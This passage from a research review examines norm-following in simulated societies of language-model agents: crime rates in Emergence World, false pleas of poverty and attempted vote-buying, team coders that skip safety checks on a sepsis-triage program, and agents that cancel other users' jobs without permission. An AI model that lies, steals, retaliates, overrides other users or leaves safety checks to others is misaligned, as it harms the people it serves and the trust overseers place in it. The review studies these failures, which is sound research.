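| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The Grok agents' violation rate fell by about nine tenths, while the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. These figures mostly indicate the opposite of the corruption that Akkil and colleagues emphasise in the announcement, where they suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

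One Claude agent, the risk researcher Kade, committed all three violations on the tenth day. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice. The paper's definition of crime excludes threats, so only the two thefts count as crimes. Kade committed no other violations during the run, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none.

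This looks more like retaliation than adopting a new norm. Nobody burned down homes in the all-Claude world, so its agents had nothing to retaliate for and might have done the same if provoked. If Kade had learned that stealing was acceptable, it should also have stolen from agents that had done it no harm. The episode does show that designers can't use an agent's good behaviour among peaceful neighbours to predict how it will react to arson.

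Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok agents' improvement to the law-abiding majority around them. This is possible, but the agents' roles also changed. In the all-Grok world, the first fights involved the intelligence specialist, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. In the mixed world, Grok kept only the intelligence specialist role, and that agent committed nine of Grok's ten violations. The other two roles went to Gemini agents. Grok agents also tended to retaliate immediately, so ten of them could keep a feud going in a way that three among calmer neighbours could not.

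Two Gemini agents, Flora and the behaviour analyst Mira, account for 216 of the 237 violations, or 91 per cent. A third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator Anchor, committed only three. As a share of their actions, the three agents' rates were 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent, so the average for the model hides large differences between agents. (The paper is also inconsistent about Flora's arsons, with 28 in one place and 56 in another.)

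The model still matters. The risk researcher's violation rate was 0.07 per cent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world and 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok world. To isolate the influence of the other nine agents, an experimenter would have to change only those agents, keep the remaining agent's model and role the same, and repeat the run many times.

Crimes in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests the agents may have developed some restraint, but according to the announcement, seven of the ten had died by then, which left fewer agents to commit crimes. The announcement also describes Mira casting the decisive vote for its own removal. This probably happened in the mixed world, since nobody died in the all-Claude and all-Gemini worlds, the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and the Grok agents lasted only four days. If so, the town removed one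 of its two worst offenders, which would lower the crime count without making any other agent more law-abiding.

### Lies in the society without crime

Punching, stealing and burning each require a dedicated tool, so the program can count them exactly. Akkil and colleagues call these hard violations. Soft violations, such as lying or buying votes, happen through ordinary speech. The log search described earlier covered all 70,489 actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accusations of deception, and those that the records confirmed, were:

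| World | Accusations | Confirmed | False pleas of poverty among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 29 | 18 | 18 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| All Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| All Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The society with no crimes therefore had the most confirmed deception. In a typical case, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would soon shut down unless they sent it one, but the ledger showed that it still had some. The researchers did not count the other 11 accusations in the all-Claude world, which concerned false claims that agents spread as part of declared experiments on each other.

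The ranking is weaker evidence against Claude than it appears. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, and all 29 accusations come from about six episodes. The all-Claude society also lasted much longer than some others, so its 18 false pleas amount to about 1.2 a day, compared with one a day in the all-Grok society. Eight accusations in the all-Gemini society could be neither confirmed nor refuted, and the model making the accusations came from the same family as the agents there.

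It is also unclear whether lying broke a designed norm. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but they define soft violations as acts that break no explicit rule, and the prompt they print doesn't forbid lying. The agents may therefore have lied without breaking any rule they were given. In the mixed world, none of the confirmed lies came from a Claude agent, but there were only two Claude agents, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

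Agents in several worlds also tried to buy votes. Agents in the all-Grok society alone made about 25 offers, but only two deals went through across all five worlds. The recipient later refunded one of them, and no bribe succeeded. A designer who counted offers would therefore see far more corruption than one who counted completed deals.

Short tests of agents can miss these violations. Akkil and colleagues argue that a society's fate is essentially settled within the first week. The crime counts fit that claim, but the accusations of deception in the all-Claude world began only on the tenth day, so a week-long test there would have found no crimes and no accusations. The accusations could stem from growing familiarity, a shortage of credits or the agents' own new laws, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

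### Teams in which nobody checks the whole system

Compliance can also fall when an agent works only with cooperative copies of itself. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task either to one agent or to a team running on the same model. In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one part. In the basic version, the coders could not talk to each other.

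In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents' safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and their business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose which one to give up. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, and a program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases. Meeting the safety goal means catching at least 27 cases, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average.

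The other task was to recommend 50 news articles with as much readership and as little misinformation as possible, where the popular articles were mostly false. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how far the basic team fell below the single agent, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught or of recommended articles free of misinformation:

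| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A designer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's behaviour alone, or even from how its teams did on another task.

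Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Some left the problem to another agent, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it.

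The researchers checked this explanation by comparing runs in which agents had tested, noticed and fixed problems to the same extent. In the sepsis task, this reduced the average gap between teams and single agents from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the gap fell only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of it. Even the sepsis result is only a correlation, because the agents chose whether to test. The model that classified their behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

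Several changes to the team raised its average safety score:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| One coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

A safety lead and a written specification from the manager together worked best. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The specification instead seems to have made each coder more cautious in its own part, though it did not make agents test more often.

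Peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system also failed to close the gap. Like the safety lead, these coders had instructions to fix problems in any part, so they didn't lack authority. The likely difference is that checking the whole program was the lead's assigned job, while the others had to do it in addition to writing their own parts. A norm addressed to everyone may achieve less than the same norm addressed to one agent.

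Teams that missed sick patients were often closer to their budget, so a low safety score in these tasks isn't simply disobedience. Coders that stayed within their assigned part were also following a sensible rule. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents that act beyond their assignment can cause harm too.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but agents that work for different people usually don't, even if nobody means any harm. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge changes before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and people placing a joint order or booking.

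Agents in the standard teams could send each other messages. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result for the group, or for the clinic, the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic found a new one for the patient who had to make way:

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
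| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. Part of the coordinator's advantage comes from seeing every request in one place, so the gap doesn't measure how selfish the separate agents were.

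With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some of the stopped jobs mattered less than those that replaced them. Respect for other users' property therefore lowered the group's score here, whereas it helped the group in the food model, where every theft delayed a meal.

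Paliskara and colleagues then tried to improve the teams. For the computing budget, they added a lead with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. With 4 or 8 users, these teams outperformed the coordinator. In the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent with Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent with Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators didn't receive these instructions.

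A lead did not help with joint orders, where the main problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always received the user's special request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the request. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 46 per cent succeeded without any change and 47 per cent when only a lead could place the order. When the program blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded. With Sonnet 5, the block raised success from 30 to 62 per cent. An instruction not to order too early or override others helped less, and agents still overrode each other's choices.

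## Testing whether a society has the norm it was given

When the program blocked premature orders, more users got what they had asked for, but the agents had not become more considerate. Counting only successful orders would not show this. Most attempts to measure norms have the same problem, because agents can behave as a norm requires even when no norm is influencing them.

### Counting compliance

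*A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) explains that researchers usually say a norm has emerged once a predetermined percentage of agents follow it. Because researchers use very different thresholds, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same run. The hawks and doves, for example, settled at equal numbers. A researcher using a threshold of 35 per cent would report two norms, "always fight" and "never fight", while one using 100 per cent would report none.

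*Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) defines a norm simply as behaviour that is common in a society, but behaviour can be common for reasons unrelated to a rule. For example, the GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World committed only two crimes, largely because they did very little.

Counting opportunities as well as violations would help. Suppose two societies each have ten thefts, but agents had 1,000 chances to steal in the first and 20 in the second. Agents held back 99 per cent of the time in the first society and half the time in the second. Akkil and colleagues divided violations by all actions, most of which were not opportunities to steal. Even a rate per opportunity doesn't explain why agents hold back.

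### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge propose a definition based on research into animal behaviour. They avoid definitions that require human abilities, such as sharing intentions or reasoning about other people's beliefs, because language models might sustain norms by other means. Their definition has three parts:

1. The members of a community behave alike in some respect.
2. They maintain this behaviour socially. Agents can affect one another, each has a stake in something, and others can reward or punish it through that stake.
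3. Other communities in similar conditions can settle on different behaviour.

Each part comes with a test:

| What the experimenter checks | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Do agents become more alike? | There is no regularity to explain |
| Does the behaviour stop when agents can no longer reward or punish each other? | Environmental scaffolding or an emulated regularity, unless the agents maintained the behaviour earlier |
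| Do repeated runs settle on different outcomes? | Social scaffolding |

In environmental scaffolding, the surroundings produce the behaviour, as with the animals that drink at the same pool. In social scaffolding, agents push each other towards the behaviour, but every community ends up with the same behaviour. Anagnou and Salge's example is high-speed trading. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Each firm invests in speed because its rivals do, and no such market settles at a slower speed.

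A survey of more than 300 Indian villages found that nearly all landowners and labourers within a village split harvests on the same terms, but that the terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil and rainfall. Local custom seems to set the shares, though farming conditions may explain why people share harvests at all.

The exception in the second row covers habits that outlast their enforcement. If agents once punished theft and nobody steals after the punishments end, not stealing still counts as a norm. Villatoro and colleagues' internalisers could qualify this way.

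### Stakes that come from training

An emulated regularity is one that a model has copied from the writing of other communities that maintained it. Anagnou and Salge illustrate this with *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025), in which a model was given questions it could answer correctly on its own. When the prompt first showed several other "participants" all giving the same wrong answer, the model often switched to that answer. The participants were only lines of text, so they couldn't reward or punish the model.

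Anagnou and Salge say that such a model has an emulated stake: it acts as if agreeing with the group mattered, because its training data came from people to whom agreement did matter. Training the models to follow instructions reduced conformity, sharply in some and slightly in others, which suggests that the conformity came from the earlier training on text.

But the model may just have treated the other answers as evidence, since it conformed more when uncertain. In a 2026 experiment, Bito and colleagues used questions with no correct answer to separate the two explanations. Five of the six models conformed more under social pressure, for instance when ballots carried names or votes would count in a performance review. So the models' conformity seems to be at least partly social.

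In most experiments, the prompt specifies what the agents stand to gain or lose, so researchers learn little about which norms models would form without a score defining what matters. For example, a company might tell a purchasing agent to get a good deal, while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. No payoff table specifies how much each goal matters.

### Do naming conventions pass?

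Anagnou and Salge apply their tests to the naming game described earlier, in which agents earn points for picking the same name as their partner. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave each agent a record of its last five encounters but did not tell it that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models, populations agreed on a name by about the fifteenth round, so the behaviour passes the first test. It also passes the third, but only weakly, because some names win much more often than others.

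The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents had no significant preference in their first encounter. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in its history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this add up over many encounters.

Anagnou and Salge also consider the second part of their definition satisfied, since agents can raise or lower each other's scores. But nobody has removed the payoffs to see whether agreement stops. Agreement might continue, because agents would still see their partners' choices and could copy them out of a habit learned in training.

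Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised the related objection that the agents might be reproducing published research on how conventions form. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program makes agents drop other names after a match, which favours agreement from the start.

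In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended that rule as a standard part of the game. They also reported that every model they asked answered that it was playing against one partner. If agents rigidly repeated their first successful name, different pairs would get stuck on different names and the population would never agree. Recalled knowledge may well explain why agents try to match, but it doesn't indicate whether to choose Q or M. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from the first test more than that from the third.

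Population size complicates the third test, because outcomes become more predictable as populations grow. In an example from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agents chose between two words. In four populations of increasing size, the favoured word became the convention 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of the time. By Anagnou and Salge's definition, the convention is a norm in the smaller populations and social scaffolding in the largest.

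The conclusion also depends on how many times the experimenter runs the game. In the third of those populations, the less popular word won 1.9 per cent of the time. An experimenter who ran the game 20 times with that population would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing that word win, and might wrongly conclude that only one outcome was possible. It would take about 160 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it win at least once.

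### Two designed norms under the same tests

Anagnou and Salge developed their tests mainly to find norms that nobody designed. An experimenter can also run them on designed norms, but the verdicts below are this report's extension of their method.

The ownership rule in the food model fails these tests. In a uniform society, every norm-follower spares owners from the first step, so the agents' behavior has no room to become more alike. In a half-and-half society, half of the agents spare owners throughout. If the experimenter made attacks harmless and removed every other way for agents to affect each other, norm-followers would still spare owners, because their program gives them no alternative. They also don't settle on a different rule in any of the 100 runs. The rule comes from the programmer, not from the surroundings or from competition, so neither kind of scaffolding describes it well.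 According to Morris-Martin and colleagues, some researchers would not say that a society operates through norms if its agents always comply. Experimenters can still use the food model to measure what the rule does for a society, but not to test whether a society would keep it.

Adding reputation doesn't change this conclusion. Norm-followers stop sparing a known cheater, so it loses energy, but it never learns to respect owners to avoid that loss. It therefore doesn't act as if its reputation mattered to it. Vinitsky and colleagues' berry planters are better candidates for having a norm, because they learned from being zapped and some groups settled on a colour that others did not.

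A ban on theft in a prompt is harder to judge, because language-model agents could steal and might respond to punishment. An experimenter could run a town like Emergence World in four versions, with and without the ban, and with and without ways for agents to reward or punish each other. The results would help to identify what keeps theft rare:

| Versions in which theft is rare | Likely reason |
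|---|---|
| All four | The models' training, or too little to gain |
| Both with the ban | The instruction |
| Both with rewards and punishments | The reactions of other agents |
| Only the one with both | Agents enforcing a rule that they were told |

Only the last two patterns would pass the second test. Akkil and colleagues did not run these comparisons, so the absence of crime in their all-Claude society is compatible with any of the four. To remove the ban fully, the experimenter would have to delete it from the tool descriptions as well as the prompt, and rename the tool for taking credits, because its current name contains the word "steal".

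### Norms that should hold in every run

The third test creates a problem for ethical norms. If agents learned to punish theft and theft disappeared in every one of 100 runs, most designers would be delighted, but under Anagnou and Salge's definition this would count as social scaffolding, like the race between trading firms.

They include the third test because norms are partly arbitrary. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, and as Boyd and Richerson argued, punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. Even a ban on theft has arbitrary details, such as whether food left unattended for three days has an owner and how much a thief should repay. Societies that forbid theft can differ on these details, just as villages share harvests on different terms, so an experimenter could apply the third test to them.

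This saves the test in some cases, but it is still too strict a requirement for designed norms. A designer wants to know whether agents uphold the ban, which the second test addresses. If outcomes differed across runs, the norm would be arbitrary in Anagnou and Salge's sense, but some societies might also end up with a norm that permits theft.

The third test is more useful to designers as a warning. They could also start some runs with agents that tolerate theft. If those societies come to reject theft, the ban doesn't depend on a favourable start. If they continue to tolerate it while others continue to reject it, the designer has to establish the norm before releasing the agents. Anagnou and Salge exclude this second case from their third test because they count only outcomes that societies can reach from similar starting points. The case still matters in practice, since designers often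 choose the starting point.

Starting conditions may matter more in larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 language-model agents choosing between two opinions. As group size increased, the majority's influence on agents stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' bias towards one of the opinions tended to weaken. A large group may therefore be harder to correct if most of its agents start with a bad opinion.

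### How measurements mislead

Agents' statements are poor evidence of whether they follow a norm. The all-Gemini society in Emergence World added 12 articles to its constitution during a run in which its members committed 683 crimes. The mixed society added 15, although only three of its agents survived. Anagnou and Salge suggest making sanctions harsher and observing what changes. If agents apologize more but otherwise behave the same, the sanction is not affecting anything they act as if they care about.

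Using a language model to judge behaviour introduces other errors. A check against the records confirmed fewer than half of the judge's accusations of deception in the mixed society. In some cases, the judge accused agents of inventing thefts and fires that had really happened. A society whose members report crimes honestly could therefore look more dishonest than one whose members keep quiet about them.

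Repeating a run many times reduces the effect of chance, but only rebuilding the simulation can show whether a result depends on details of the program. Hales and the original researchers each ran their version of the food model 100 times. Among uniform norm-followers, average strength typically varied by about 27 units from run to run in both versions. It differed by 1,134 units between the versions, about 40 times as much, because Hales had changed the order in which agents act, which nobody had identified as important. *The Role of Mutation in Norm Emergence* confirmed that Axelrod's norms game is also sensitive to such details.

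The rules of the simulated world can also determine the outcome in advance. Attacks in the food model are so wasteful that a rule against them almost had to help a society where everyone followed it and put norm-followers at a disadvantage among cheaters. If stolen food were ready to eat and attacks used no energy, theft would mostly move energy between agents, and the rule would probably do little for average strength.

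With language models, the prompt can have the same effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, version of September 2026) reviewed 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent models rated about half of the prompts as steering agents more than necessary. Given the instructions, they also correctly identified the simulation's purpose 65 per cent of the time. In one experiment on fake news, the original prompt included an instruction to favour information that fits the agent's beliefs. When the experiment was reproduced, removing that instruction reduced the share of agents that believed the fake news from 56 to 33 per cent.

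These figures are rough because the judges were language models and agreed only moderately with people about which prompts were steering. The review also concludes from five reproductions that collective patterns "often vanish or reverse" under better conditions, though the original pattern of social networks survived in one of them. Its standards are for simulations meant to represent people. The review accepts that someone studying how selfish agents behave under a ban has to make some agents selfish. But it would be a mistake to tell agents to respect property and then report that respect for property had emerged.

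### A study of a ban on theft

A convincing study could start with the four versions of the town, give the tools neutral names, and record every opportunity to steal. Agents should have enough to live on and enough to do, so that neither starvation nor inactivity determines the result. Removing enforcement from some societies at the start and from others halfway through would distinguish norms that need constant enforcement from those that agents have internalised. Morris-Martin and colleagues say it is an open question whether agents would follow norms at all if nobody punished violations.

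The experimenter could then add cheaters in steps, for example 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the population. Flint Ashery and colleagues did something similar with the naming game. Once a population had agreed on a name, they added agents that always used another one. The rest switched only when these agents made up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the name. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker name without any such agents. The size of the group needed to overturn a norm is a better measure of its strength than the share of agents who follow it when nobody is challenging it.

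For theft, the experimenter should count agents that rob only known thieves separately from those that start robbing everyone. The first group may still hold the norm in the modified form that Hales's agents followed, while the second has abandoned it.

Changing the payoffs would test whether agents understand what the ban is for. The experimenter could raise the amount a thief can take in one version and, in another, let an agent take an unused tool to save a neighbour's life. If agents refuse in both cases, they may be following the wording regardless of its purpose. Designers would need to decide beforehand which response they want, because otherwise they could count either one as a success.

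Every combination needs many runs, which takes a lot of computation when each run lasts 15 days. Flint and colleagues avoided this by running their large simulations from each model's stored choices. This was practical because an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 possible memories. A town with more than 120 tools and open conversation has far too many possible situations for this method.

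For such towns, Anagnou and Salge suggest restoring a past state from the logs and continuing from there without some of the ways agents can affect each other. An experimenter could return to the morning before a theft, remove the other agents' power to punish, and run the next day 50 times. This would take much less time than repeating the full 15 days each time, but agents that remember earlier punishments might still avoid stealing for a while.
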